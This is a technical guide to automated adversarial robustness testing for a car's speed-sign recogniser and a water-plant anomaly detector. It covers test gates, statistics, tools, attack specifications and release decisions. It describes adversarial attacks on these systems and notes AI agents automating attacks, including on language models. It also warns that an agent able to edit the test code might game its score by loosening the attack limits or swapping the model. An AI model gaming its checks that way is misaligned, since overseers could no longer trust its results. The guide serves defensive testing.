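The quick checks can be enough to reject a model, but passing them is only weak evidence that it is robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested published robust models on 1,000 photographs with both PGD and AutoAttack. For 11 of the models, PGD gave a robust accuracy 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points higher than AutoAttack, and it ranked two of them in the wrong order. The gap varies too much between models for a team to correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

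Each kind of change needs its own trigger:

| Change | What it triggers |
|---|---|
| Code around the model, such as the rule for combining frames | Quick checks, then recorded drives |
| New images or labels | Provenance checks and a label audit before training, then candidate tests |
| New compression setting, compiler or chip | Stored stickers on the compressed file, then candidate tests |
| New lens or image processing | Candidate tests with new images, then bench and track |
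| New pump, sensor or wiring in the plant | Candidate tests with updated physical limits |
| New version of the attack tool | Tests on models with known weaknesses, then on the current release |
| Newly published attack | That attack on the current release and on older versions still in use |
| Three months without a change | Candidate tests on the current release with fresh samples |

Teams easily overlook changes to compression settings. For example, an engineer might change one line so that the tool rounds weights to 8 bits instead of 16. This slightly shifts nearly every output of the model, even without retraining. The tests should therefore run whenever the hash of the shipped file changes, whatever the cause.

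Tests for a newly published attack are harder to trigger automatically because nothing in the product has changed. Somebody has to read the paper and decide whether the attacker's access and permitted changes match a path in the TARA. That person should then reproduce the published result on the paper's model before trying the attack on the product. Otherwise, a failed attack may only mean that the copy of the attack program doesn't work.

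### The parts of an automated test

*Approaching the Automation of Cyber Security Testing of Connected Vehicles*, by Marksteiner and Ma (2019) of AVL and Bosch Engineering, divides automated security testing of cars into three parts: interfaces to the system under test, a source of formal attack descriptions, and a central service that runs the workflow and collects results. Marksteiner and Ma planned a demonstrator but had not yet built one. The open problems they listed included a standard interface and a way to move a test from one system to another.

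The division still suits machine learning. The attack specification supplies the formal description, and a continuous integration server can run the workflow. The interface takes the most work, because most attack libraries need a model they can call from Python, while the car maker has a sealed unit that takes video and sends messages on the vehicle network. Somebody has to write an adapter that feeds in each clip, waits for the result, clears the unit's sign memory and restarts the unit if it crashes.

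The server must also produce valid attacks without a person inspecting each one. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, say this requires changes to the input that suit the application, preserve the input's meaning or function, need little human work, and are adjustable enough to explore many inputs. They split an attack into a function that makes permitted changes and an optimiser that chooses the function's settings.

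In Windows malware, for example, one misplaced byte can stop the program from running. An earlier attack could break the file, so it had to run the altered program in a sandbox at every step. That check is unnecessary if the attack only makes changes that are designed to keep the file format valid. Similarly, for the water tank, the optimiser can choose a false inflow and the program can calculate the matching level, instead of generating arbitrary readings and discarding those that violate the tank's balance.

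### Why acceptable models fail

Suppose the limit on the attack success rate is 5%. For each candidate, the server draws 200 fresh samples, each with a new sticker, sign and viewing conditions, and blocks the candidate if more than 10 attacks succeed. A model with a true rate of 4% meets the limit, but the number of successes $X$ varies from one draw to the next:

$$P(X \ge 11) = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{200}{k}\,0.04^k\,0.96^{200-k} \approx 0.18$$

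The gate therefore blocks, by chance, about 18% of models whose true rate is 4%. If it applies the same rule separately to stickers, projected light and changes to the whole image, and the true rate is 4% for each, it blocks about 45%. It also wrongly passes 34% of models whose true rate is 6%.

Engineers who see a gate fail for no apparent reason tend to run it again. If they can run it up to three times, the model with a true rate of 6% passes about 71% of the time. The server should keep every result and prevent anyone from replacing a failure with a later pass.

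Some test failures have nothing to do with the model. If the attack program crashes after ten images and the script counts the remaining 190 as unsuccessful attacks, the reported attack success rate will be close to zero and the candidate will pass. Besides pass and fail, the server needs a "no result" outcome that blocks the candidate until someone repairs the test.

### Confidence bounds

A better rule blocks or approves a model only when the samples support the decision. With 200 samples, a limit of 5% and 95% confidence for each decision, it looks like this:

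| Successful attacks | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The true rate is below 5% | Approve |
| 5 to 15 | The samples can't settle it | Continue development, draw more samples before release |
| 16 or more | The true rate is above 5% | Block |

This rule wrongly blocks the model with a true rate of 4% only 0.7% of the time, instead of 18%, and still blocks 86% of models with a true rate of 10%. But it immediately approves the 4% model only about one time in ten. The team needs around 3,700 samples for a 90% chance of proving that such a model meets the limit, but just over 300 for a model with a true rate of 2%. Aiming for a true rate well below the limit can therefore save more testing than any improvement to the gate. As with the sticker trials, the team has to set the plan for extra samples in advance.

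A percentage limit doesn't suit the plant detector, because the recordings contain too few attacks. The integrator can instead list the incidents that would hurt people, such as a concealed overdose of a chemical, and require the detector to raise an alarm for each one at 20 different starting times. A single miss blocks the detector, and an engineer investigates the miss.

### Fixed and fresh samples

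Testing two versions on different samples adds noise to the comparison, because some signs are easier to attack than others. For regression tests, the server should use the same images, viewing conditions and random seeds every time.

Suppose attacks succeed on 40 of 1,000 images with the old model and on 52 of 1,000 with the new one. If the models were tested on different images, chance could easily explain the difference. If they were tested on the same images, the server can ignore those where the result didn't change. Suppose attacks succeed on 16 images only with the new model and on four only with the old one. If both models were equally robust, a split at least this bad for the new model would occur about 0.6% of the time, so the regression is almost certainly real.

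The server should compute the attack again for each model. Stickers computed for an earlier model can fail against a new version simply because its parameters are different. Replaying stored stickers is a useful quick check for whether an old failure has returned, but it is weak evidence of robustness to new stickers.

Fixed samples become less useful the more often a team uses them to make decisions. Suppose developers try 20 variants that all have a true rate of 6%, and measure each on 200 samples. If the variants' errors are unrelated, the best one will typically score about 3%, so the developers will choose it and believe it meets the limit. When the variants are all tested on the same images, their errors overlap, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

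Tests of each release candidate need fresh samples, preferably drawn by people who don't train the model. If attacks succeed clearly more often on the fresh samples than on the fixed set, the team should replace the fixed set.

### Gates need the worst case

Talluri's test framework, Auto-ART, combines its results in a security score:

$$S = 0.4\,A + 0.4\,(1-\bar{a}) + 0.2\,C$$

Here $A$ is ordinary accuracy, $\bar{a}$ is the average success rate of all attacks, and $C$ is the share of inputs with a robustness certificate. For example, a model might have 95% accuracy and 50% certified robustness, with nine attacks that each succeed 5% of the time and a tenth attack that always succeeds. The average attack success rate is then 14.5%, and the score is $0.38 + 0.342 + 0.10$, or about 0.82.

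A second model has the same accuracy and certified share, but each of the ten attacks succeeds 15% of the time. Its score is 0.820, slightly below the first model's 0.822, although an attacker can defeat the first model at will. A supplier could even raise the score by adding attacks that never work. Ten of them would raise the first model's score from 0.82 to 0.85.

A gate should instead compare the worst result for each attack specification against that specification's limit. If the server combines attacks sample by sample, as in the earlier 11% example, it gets one count per specification. The confidence bounds above then still apply.

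Auto-ART records worst-case results, and its gate settings are adjustable. But Talluri's sample configuration accepts an attack success rate of up to 60%, 12 times the sign recogniser's limit. It also fails every model flagged for gradient masking, although the earlier comparison with Croce and Hein's results showed that this flag is doubtful. A gate that used the sample settings would let weak models through and might block sound ones.

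### Computing cost and screening

Hardware limits the candidate tests more than computing does. An attack of 10,000 queries takes five and a half hours on a development unit, so 59 trials would occupy one unit for almost 14 days. The supplier can instead run the same queries directly on the model, where 200 trials take less than six hours at 10 milliseconds per query. Only the successful stickers then need to be tested on the bench.

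Poisoning tests also take a lot of computing time. The 15 training runs described earlier would take 300 GPU-hours if each took 20. It makes sense to repeat these tests when a data source or the training method changes, rather than for every candidate.

Auto-ART tries to save computing time by screening models before attacking them. The screen uses the values in the model's second-to-last layer, which represent each image just before the final classification. It compares $d_b$, the average distance between the centres of different classes, with $d_w$, the average distance from an image to the centre of its own class:

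$$\text{RDI} = \frac{d_b - d_w}{d_b}$$

If the distances are 10 and 3, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI) is 0.7. Auto-ART rates anything above 0.7 as highly robust. The idea is that an attacker must change an image more when the classes are well separated.

Talluri reports that the screen takes about 12 GPU-seconds per model, compared with 360 for full AutoAttack. But the paper's runtime table lists 1,080 to 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack, depending on the network, and another table gives the 30-fold speed-up as relative to PGD. The 360 seconds therefore probably refers to a lighter attack.

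The screen ranked ten published models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack. In the printed results, 42 of the 45 pairs are in the same order, and the models in the other three pairs differ by about half a point of robust accuracy. This is still weak evidence for using the screen as a gate, because all ten models classify 32-by-32-pixel photographs and Talluri tuned the score's thresholds on those same ten. All ten also came from a leaderboard of models with defences. An ordinary network can separate its classes very well on clean images and still fail under almost any attack, so the screen may rate a model highly because it has no defence.

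Screening cuts computing time by less than a factor of 30, because a model that passes the screen still needs the full attack. If a team makes 30 candidates a week and the screen correctly rejects half, screening saves about half the computing time. Even without screening, 30 runs of 5,420 seconds take only 45 GPU-hours, or about $90 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Screening makes more sense for detectors that process large images, but nobody has calibrated this score for them.

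### Choosing tools

Four open-source tools cover different parts of this testing: the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* from LF AI & Data, Auto-ART, Microsoft's *Counterfit* and NIST's *Dioptra*. The date of ART's last code change comes from OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (as of June 2026), and the date for Counterfit comes from Ecosyste.ms (as of March 2025).

| Tool | Function | Upkeep | Fit with an industrial toolchain |
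|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Library of evasion, poisoning and extraction attacks, with support for object detectors | Last code change December 2025 | Runs in any Python job, but leaves gates and test records to the user |
| Counterfit | Command-line layer over existing attack libraries, for images, text and tables | Last code change October 2023 | Installation guide uses Python 3.8, and the sample targets include no object detector |
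| Dioptra | Platform that runs experiments and stores their full history | Release 1.1.0, in active development | Other programs can control it; attacks come in as plug-ins |
| Auto-ART | More than 50 attacks with screening, reports and gates | New, from an independent researcher | Runs in continuous integration and produces machine-readable reports |

A sensible combination for the sign recogniser is ART for the attacks and Dioptra for running and recording them. Dioptra saves a snapshot of everything an experiment uses, so an assessor can repeat the test later. NIST's *Entrypoints Explanation* describes how it also checks that the steps of a test fit together before starting, which avoids finding a mismatch after hours of computing. NIST's intended uses for Dioptra include testing during acquisition, which is the car maker's situation. But release 1.1.0 has user accounts without access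 controls, which are "coming soon", so a car maker that tests competing suppliers' models should run a separate installation for each supplier.

Even a maintained tool can drop features that an old product needs. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists support for newer versions of the YOLO object detector, but also the removal of TensorFlow 1, MXNet and the attacks that worked only with those frameworks. Cars stay on the road for well over a decade, so a team should archive the working test environment with each released model.

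Attackers can also target the server that runs the tests. ART has a component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine learning jobs on a cluster. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes the pickle problem in this component, where loading a malicious model file lets it run code on the server. A second flaw lets an attacker run code by hiding it in the test settings, and Averlon's *CVE-2026-31228* gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Both flaws affect ART versions up to 1.20.1.

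A supplier's model file should run in an isolated container with no access to the internet, signing keys or other suppliers' files. The team can delete the container after each test.

Auto-ART also maps test results to laws and standards, but such mappings go out of date quickly. Talluri's paper gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's high-risk obligations, but the EU has since postponed them. A company should keep its legal mapping outside the test tool, where a lawyer can correct it.

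Energy companies can also use the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which the U.S. Department of Energy describes as a place to upload models that support operations, planning or grid management and run adversarial tests on them. For the water plant, a few scripts on the integrator's own server are probably enough.

### Qualifying the test tool under ISO 26262

If a safety argument relies on an attack test, ISO 26262 requires the company to assess how much it can trust the tool that runs the test. The company first assesses tool impact, which is whether a malfunction in the tool could put an error into a safety-related product or fail to reveal one. If neither is possible, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, the company rates how likely its process is to prevent or detect the malfunction.

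| Could a malfunction affect safety? | Confidence that the process prevents or detects it | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | TCL1 | None |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | None |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Required |
| Yes | Low or none | TCL3 | Required, with stricter methods at some risk levels |

An attack program can't add an error to the model, but it can fail to detect one. For example, if it mixes up two class numbers, it may wrongly report that no attack turned a "30" into an "80". Without another check, nobody would notice the mistake, so the tool would be rated TCL3. A compression tool can put an error directly into the product, so it also needs this assessment.

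The standard accepts four methods of qualifying a tool: confidence from earlier use, an evaluation of how the developers built the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development under a safety standard. It highly recommends the first two for the lowest of the four risk levels and the last two for the highest. The audit trial suggested the lowest level for sign reading that helps to regulate speed. An open-source attack library has many users, but few of them work on comparable projects, so validation is usually the most practical method.

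The team can validate the tool every night by attacking models with known weaknesses. Models A and D from the earlier table are suitable, with expected robust accuracies of about 44% and zero. If any result is outside its expected range, the server reports "no result" for that night's candidates. These checks may also raise confidence that the process will detect a tool malfunction, which lowers the level of qualification the tool requires.

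Qualification applies to a specific version, configuration and use of a tool, but a security team wants to add attacks as soon as researchers publish them. To avoid requalifying the whole tool for each new attack, the team can split it into a small, stable core and attack plug-ins. The plug-ins only propose altered inputs. The core loads the model, checks that each change is within the permitted limits, runs the altered input and counts the result. A faulty plug-in can then miss a weakness, but it can't make the core accept an invalid attack or miscount a valid one. The team qualifies the core once and tests each new plug-in on the models with known weaknesses.

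Industrial companies that follow IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, make a similar distinction. A test tool that can only miss a fault belongs to class T2, while a compiler or compression tool that can create one belongs to class T3 and needs more evidence.

### AI agents and the work left for people

Adaptive attacks are hard to automate because each one has to exploit the particular defence it targets, but AI agents are starting to do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the benchmark's exercise-style defences but only 37% of those in the original research code. The 75% and 13% given earlier are for Claude Sonnet 3.5 alone. Claude Opus 4 did only slightly better than Sonnet 3.5 on the exercises (79%) but more than twice as well on the research code (30%).

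Those models are now several generations old. More recently, in *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly invented attacks on language models, tested them and built on the results without human help. The attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining and tuning known ideas. *Claudini* argues that this kind of automated search should be the minimum test for any defence. Its attacks required white-box access and did not target cameras, but a car maker could reasonably ask a supplier to test an input filter in the same way.

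Agents suit this task because a program can check their success. *AutoAdvExBench* explains that the program only has to measure the model's accuracy on the altered images. This check works only if the agent can't edit the test code. Otherwise, the agent might raise its score by enlarging the permitted sticker or replacing the model. It should therefore submit its images to the qualified core, which runs on another machine and rejects any that break the specification.

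Physical tests still need people to print stickers, set up signs and drive, but the server can select the stickers for the next track day and run bench trials overnight.

Judging harm is probably the hardest task to automate, because the specification covers only the harms someone thought of. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that weak evaluations slowed research even on simple problems such as small pixel changes, and that the problems researchers now study in language models are less clearly defined. A driving model that describes scenes in words would create the same difficulty in cars, because there is no simple rule for deciding whether a slightly wrong description is dangerous.

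A test script can misjudge attacks even on simple sign classes. Under the requirement, an attack succeeds if the unit reports a limit at least 20 km/h above the posted one. If a sticker makes the unit read "30" as "end of all restrictions", the output contains no number, so the script records a failed attack, although the car may accelerate more than it would for an "80". An engineer who reviews 50 supposedly failed attacks before each release has a good chance of noticing this if it happens regularly, and can then add the missing class to the specification.

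## Making attacks, defences and thresholds configurable

A car maker rarely sells just one version of its sign recogniser. It may have six vehicle variants with different cameras, sell them in markets with different road signs, and buy units from two suppliers. A test suite written for one combination can be meaningless for another. British signs give speed limits in miles per hour, so an attacker's goal of "at least 20 km/h above the posted limit" must be restated for Britain. A camera with half as many pixels across its view records the sticker at 80 metres as about three pixels instead of 12. In another water plant, the attacker can falsify a different set of sensors because the controllers are wired differently.

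A company can write one test program that reads its settings from a file, the attack specification, instead of writing a new suite for each product. The file has to cover the attacker's goal, access and effort, the permitted changes, the sensor and process constraints, the metric and its limit, the defence settings and the target hardware.

*Scenarios*, from the open-source test framework Armory, is a useful precedent. It describes each scenario under headings such as the adversary's objectives, operating environment and capabilities, the metrics, and the baseline attacks and defences. The scenarios include adversarial patches in simulated driving scenes and poisoned images of German traffic signs. A company using this format has to add a pass limit and record which requirement each field comes from.

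### The sign recogniser's specification

The notes after the # signs give the source of each field.

```yaml
id: sticker-raises-limit        # threat scenario in the TARA
target:
  file: hash of shipped model   # release record
  hardware: camera unit, 8-bit  # Automotive SPICE MLE.4, deployed model
goal:
  raise_kmh: 20                 # security goal on manipulated signs
  also: end_of_restrictions     # review of supposedly failed attacks
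  lasts_s: 1.0                  # speed control's reaction time
access:
  parameters: false             # highest-rated attack path
  outputs: [class, confidence]  # vehicle network interface
effort:
  queries: 10000                # component requirement
  compute_hours: 168            # component requirement, one week
changes:
  sticker_area_max: 0.10        # component requirement
  legible_to: 9 of 10 people    # component requirement
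conditions:                     # operating conditions
  start_m: 80
  speed_kmh: [30, 50]
  light: {daylight: 0.5, dusk: 0.3, rain: 0.2}
defences:
  sign_memory: clear before each approach   # independent trials
  map_check: off                # requirement covers the unit only
attacks: [query-based, transfer]  # follows from access
metric: success per approach    # stickers persist across frames
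limit: {rate: 0.05, confidence: 0.95, trials: 93, successes: 1}
                                # component requirement and test plan
```

Writing the file shows which parts of the requirement a program can't check as written. An attack counts if the wrong speed limit lasts "long enough that the speed control acts on it", but a program needs a number, so somebody has to look up the speed control's reaction time. The one second here is a placeholder. People have to judge legibility, but only for the stickers that succeeded.

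The access field describes the attacker's access to the model, not the tester's. If one supplier discloses its model's parameters to the tester and another doesn't, the field stays the same for both, because the attacker is the same.

A second specification for the whole car can reuse most of this file, but it switches the map check on, adds the map version and sets its own limit.

### The plant detector's specification

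This specification uses the tank with a floor area of 10 square metres. The operator's process engineers, the integrator and the detector's maker each supply some of the fields.

```yaml
id: hidden-tank-overflow        # threat model
target: shipped detector on a copy of the plant server  # maker
incident: inlet opened, true inflow 25 m3/h   # process engineers
goal: no alarm before level reaches 3.0 m     # process engineers
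position: between controller and historian    # data-flow diagram
access:
  read: all sensors             # integrator, network layout
  write: [level, inflow]        # integrator, one controller's wiring
  delay_messages: false         # threat model, separate test
  parameters: false             # maker
  queries: 0                    # a failed guess could raise an alarm
  recordings_days: 30           # historian access rights
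effort:
  seconds_per_reading: 360      # sampling interval
constraints:                    # process engineers
  - abs(level_next - level - 0.01*(inflow - outflow)) <= 0.01
  - 0 <= outflow <= 20
  - if pump is off then outflow is 0
defences:
  alarm_threshold: as shipped   # maker
  flow_and_level_check: on      # plant design
metric: overflows without an alarm            # security requirement
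limit: {missed: 0, start_times: 20}           # process engineers
```

The position field determines which values the controllers receive. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* builds two cases from the same two attacks. In one, the controller acts on the false value, and the historian records the consequences. In the other, called a split view, the supervisory records look normal while the control-level records keep the attack's values. The specification above describes a split view.

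The attacker configuration needs separate fields for read and write access. Erba and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can read all the traffic but falsify only one substation's sensors from one whose read and write access are both limited to that substation. They allow their black-box attacker no queries to the detector, because testing readings on a live detector could set off the alarm. They set the limit for their white-box attack separately for each water network, at 200 attempts per reading on one and 300 on the other.

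Message timing is easy to forget. Ennaji and colleagues point out that Erba's and Zizzo's attacks both change the values in messages but not their timing. Setting the delay field to "false" at least records that this specification does not test timing.

### Interfaces for exchangeable parts

The test program also needs a structure in which engineers can replace one part without rewriting the others. The split between permitted changes and optimiser that Demetrio and colleagues use provides this. They write it as

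$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(h(x;\delta)),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\delta) \le \epsilon$$

The function $h$ turns the attacker's choices $\delta$ into a changed input, and $g$ measures the size of the change. Published attacks on image classifiers, speech recognition, spam filters and three kinds of malware detector all fit this form. For the sign, $\delta$ describes the sticker, $h$ pastes it into the video, and $g$ returns its area. To support a new market or plant, developers replace $h$ and $g$ and keep the optimiser.

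A common wrapper lets the program use different models in the same way. MIT's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) describes a minimal wrapper that requires a model only to return predictions for a batch of inputs and carry an identifier. A sealed camera unit can almost meet these requirements through its adapter, but MAITE's image classification version requires single images and a score for every class. Armory's *evaluation module* also gets a loss from the model, which helps with white-box attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) accepts tables as well as images and supports models from libraries such as scikit-learn, so it suits the plant detector.

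Interchangeable attacks exist mainly for images. HEART, an extension of ART, makes part of that library available through the MAITE interfaces. Its documentation describes GRAPHITE, a patch attack that keeps the patch to a size and shape suitable for stickers, allows for changes in viewpoint and light, and can work with only the model's predicted class. This is close to what the sign specification requires. NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability* covers sensor effects that use the same interface. Such modules can record the exact change they made to each image, which helps engineers later sort failures by cause.

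For process constraints, *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) provides a parser that reads relations written much like the three lines in the tank's file. The benchmark counts any attack that breaks a constraint as failed. This is sensible if the constraints are right, but a typing error can give the detector a perfect score. If someone enters 2.0 instead of 20 as the pump's maximum, even a normal outflow of 15 becomes invalid and no attack can succeed. The program should therefore check the constraints against a month of normal recordings before each test and report how many attacks it rejected as invalid.

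Writing constraints by hand takes time. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that studies enforce relations between values less often than simpler limits. *CaFA* (2025) derives constraints from data and moves invalid examples back to valid values. Process engineers should still review the derived rules. If two pumps never ran together in the recordings, the rules may forbid that combination even though the plant allows it, which weakens the attacker.

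The results also need a common format. Talluri's Auto-ART writes JSON and SARIF, which many development tools already read for code analysis. NIST's Dioptra composes experiments from a YAML file, the format used above. Each result should contain the hashes of the model and the specification, the tool version, the random seeds, and the numbers of successful, failed, invalid and crashed trials for each condition. A reader who has only a percentage cannot recalculate the confidence bound or see how many trials crashed.

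These tools cover most of what a team needs for the sign recogniser, but an integrator working on the plant detector still has to connect the constraint parser, the attack and the recordings.

### Choosing among 120 runs

Six vehicle variants, four sets of road signs and five attack specifications give 120 combinations. Talluri reports 360 seconds for one AutoAttack run, so all 120 would take 12 GPU-hours, or about $24 at the price assumed earlier. The longer times in Talluri's runtime table raise the total to between 36 and 181 GPU-hours. A company that can afford this should run all 120 on its servers.

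Running all 120 combinations is harder on the bench, because replaying 300 approaches takes 50 minutes per combination, or 100 hours in total. Testers usually reduce this with a covering array, which NIST (2016) defines as a matrix containing every combination of values for a chosen number of settings. In pairwise testing that number is two. The company needs at least 30 runs, because there are 30 pairs of vehicle and attack specification and each run covers one of them. This table achieves the minimum. Each cell is one run, and its number is the sign set to use.

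| Vehicle | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Every row and column contains all four sign sets, so the table covers every pair. The bench time falls to 25 hours. The saving grows with the number of settings. Adding three lighting conditions and two compression settings raises the full set to 720 runs, but 30 runs are still enough to cover every pair.

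The 30 runs leave out 90 of the 120 original combinations. Suppose vehicle 2 has a wide-angle lens, sign set 1 uses thin digits, and attack 1 is the sticker. The unit might resist the sticker with either the lens or the digits alone but fail with both. In the table, the team tests vehicle 2 with sign set 1 only under attack 4, so it would miss this failure.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that such failures are a non-negligible minority. In a web server studied by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), single values caused roughly 40% of failures and pairs of values another 30%, while three or fewer values accounted for almost 90% in total. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing all pairs is not enough. According to NIST, tests of all combinations of four to six settings found every fault that exhaustive testing found. These percentages may not apply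 to machine learning models, because the studies counted faults that either appear or don't, while a model's weakness is measured by an attack's success rate, which can rise gradually across several settings.

The team can improve coverage with little extra work by rotating the table. For each new release candidate, it raises every sign set number by one, with 4 becoming 1. After four candidates it has run all 120 combinations, though each on only one version of the model. It should also add the highest-rated combinations in the TARA to the runs for every candidate. Each run still needs its full number of trials, because pooling the 30 runs into one success rate could hide a vehicle that fails badly.

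### Passing by weakening the attacker

When tests are adjustable, a team can pass by changing the test instead of the model. Suppose sticker attacks succeed on 14% of approaches at dusk and 2% in other light. If 30% of the test approaches are at dusk, the overall rate is 5.6%, which is above the limit. If someone reduces the share of dusk approaches in the test to 20%, the rate falls to 4.4% and the model meets the requirement, even though the model and the attacker settings haven't changed.

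Small edits to the configuration can greatly change test results. In the tests by Simonetto and colleagues, one adversarially trained phishing detector had a robust accuracy of 91.8% when the permitted change was 0.5, and 0% when it was 5. In the tank example, an attacker who controls both level and inflow can satisfy every listed constraint while the tank overflows. A team whose detector keeps failing could delete "inflow" from the write list, and the failures might disappear, but that edit is justified only if an electrician has moved the sensor to another controller.

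Most weakening of tests is probably unintentional. An engineer may cut the number of queries from 10,000 to 1,000 to speed up a nightly run and forget to change it back.

The first control is a file of minimum settings that project teams can't edit. Layered configuration makes this practical. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video classifiers, separates shared defaults, local file paths, and presets for components and complete runs. Armory lets an individual test override an evaluation's defaults. A company has to add a server check that lets teams give the attacker more queries, a larger sticker or more sensors than the minimum, but rejects any run with less. Some fields, such as the goal or the mix of lighting, have no obvious stricter direction, so a reviewer should check every change to them.

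The reviewer should compare each change with the original specification as well as the latest version, because modest changes add up. Three successive cuts of 20% reduce 10,000 queries to 5,120.

Any change that makes a test easier to pass needs approval from someone who isn't responsible for the release date. If the unit comes from a supplier, the car maker must give that approval, since the supplier benefits from a pass. The request should state what has changed about the product or the attacker and include evidence, such as a new wiring diagram. If a test takes a long time to run, the team should buy more computing capacity rather than assume a weaker attacker. If the request follows a failed test, the team reruns the test on fresh samples.

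Version history shows who changed a field, when and why. Every result contains the specification's hash, so the company can find all the releases it tested under a setting that later proves too weak.

Another person should be able to repeat a run and get the same result, so the configuration has to pin the attack's code as well as its name. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result of all of them combined. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in ART. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A supplier could therefore weaken its attack considerably by switching libraries, without changing any field in the specification. This is another reason to run the nightly tests on models with known weaknesses.

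The program should also enforce the effort limit itself. Cinà and colleagues wrap each model in code that counts every query and gradient calculation, and they keep the best attack found within the limit instead of the last one.

### Common suites and tailored ones

Some researchers would rather have everybody run the same tests. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn by trial and error, argues that custom test pipelines differ in attack settings, permitted changes and metrics, so other people often can't reproduce or compare the results. A car maker choosing between two suppliers can learn very little from the percentages they report if each supplier tests against its own idea of an attacker. A fixed test suite is also harder to weaken without anyone noticing.

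But results from a fixed suite of attacks can mislead. For ordinarily trained models, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the constraints and robustness to attacks that respect them. A buyer who relied on tests that ignore the constraints could choose the worse plant detector. Talluri notes that new attacks have reversed leaderboard rankings, and lists as one of the field's riskiest assumptions the belief that a fixed suite represents safety. Developers can also tune a model to a suite they know in advance.

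Relevance matters more for a release, so the tailored specification should decide it. The car maker can still require every supplier to run a small common suite, unchanged and without a pass limit, on every candidate. The common results help the car maker compare suppliers and notice weakened tests. If the attack success rate halves in the tailored tests but stays the same in the common suite, the supplier may have added a good defence against stickers, but the reviewer should first check what changed in the specification.

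## Release decisions, field monitoring and updates

Test results are rarely all within their limits. Suppose the supplier delivers a sign recogniser trained on sticker attacks, for a car that also has the map check. Stickers fool the unit on one of 93 approaches, which the test plan allows. Projected light fools it on three of 93, which the plan doesn't allow, and the true rate could be as high as 8%. The release gate blocks the unit two months before production starts, and somebody has to decide what to do.

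The car maker can send the unit back, restrict the function or accept the risk. Suppose the car speeds up only when the map agrees with the sign reading, and the map wrongly shows the attacker's false limit at 1% of signs. An attack that fools the unit 8% of the time would then make the car speed up on 0.08% of approaches across all signs. Projectors work best in the dark, so the car maker could also have the driver confirm every higher limit at night. The car maker shouldn't raise the permitted rate for projected light to 10% and record a pass.

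### An assurance case for the sign recogniser

The company defends its release decision with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. ISO/SAE 21434 requires one for cybersecurity. The UN's new rules for automated driving require one for safety, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

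For the sign recogniser, the main claim might be: "A manipulated sign makes the car exceed the legal limit on fewer than one in 1,000 approaches." Smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit resists the specified attacker | Testers used fresh stickers and the strongest attacks that fit the specification | All 93 trials, checks for gradient masking, hash of the tested file | Did the substitute models behave like the unit? |
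| A false reading alone doesn't raise the speed | The speed control also needs the map to agree | Bench and track runs, with a correct and a wrong map | How many map entries are out of date, and can an attacker find them? |
| Nobody planted a backdoor | The supplier controlled its data, and an independent laboratory scanned the model | Provenance records, label audit, scan report | Would the scan notice a trigger that only turns "30" into "80"? |
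| The defences don't create a new hazard | The car slows gently and ignores implausible limits | Recorded drives on ordinary roads | What happens on a motorway with traffic close behind? |
| The company can detect and repair new weaknesses | It monitors the fleet and can update it | A rehearsal with a made-up report | Did the rehearsal include the supplier? |

The most serious doubt is about the main claim, because the 0.08% attack success rate is an average that includes rates of up to 8% at signs where the map is wrong in the attacker's favour. A good reviewer would make the company replace the average with two claims. The first is that a false reading never raises the speed where the map is right. The second is that where the map is wrong, attacks succeed on fewer than 10% of approaches and the company corrects the entry within 30 days. Testers can check both claims, although they sound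 less impressive than the average.

Hawkins gives a longer worked argument for a traffic-sign detector but does not consider attackers. The argument goes from the car's safety requirements to a detection score of at least 0.90, then to requirements on the data, the choice of model and the final tests. People outside the development team create the final test images, a rule that would also suit attack tests.

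A reviewer could also question several parts of his example. The car is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. The developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use, but this doesn't add the British signs that are missing. They start from a network built for an autonomous truck, so a security reviewer would ask where its weights came from. The chosen model reaches the required score up to 0.5 on a scale of simulated haze, but the requirement covers "high" fog, so somebody has to show that haze at 0.5 is at least that thick.

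### Who accepts the remaining risk

ISO/SAE 21434 sets no level at which a risk becomes too high to retain. A named manager who is responsible for the safety of the whole car, and not for the production date, should therefore decide whether to retain the risk from the projected light. The heads of safety and security should each state in writing whether they agree. The supplier can't accept the risk for the car maker, since it has no authority over the speed control or the map. In the water plant, the owner makes the decision and the integrator only supplies the facts.

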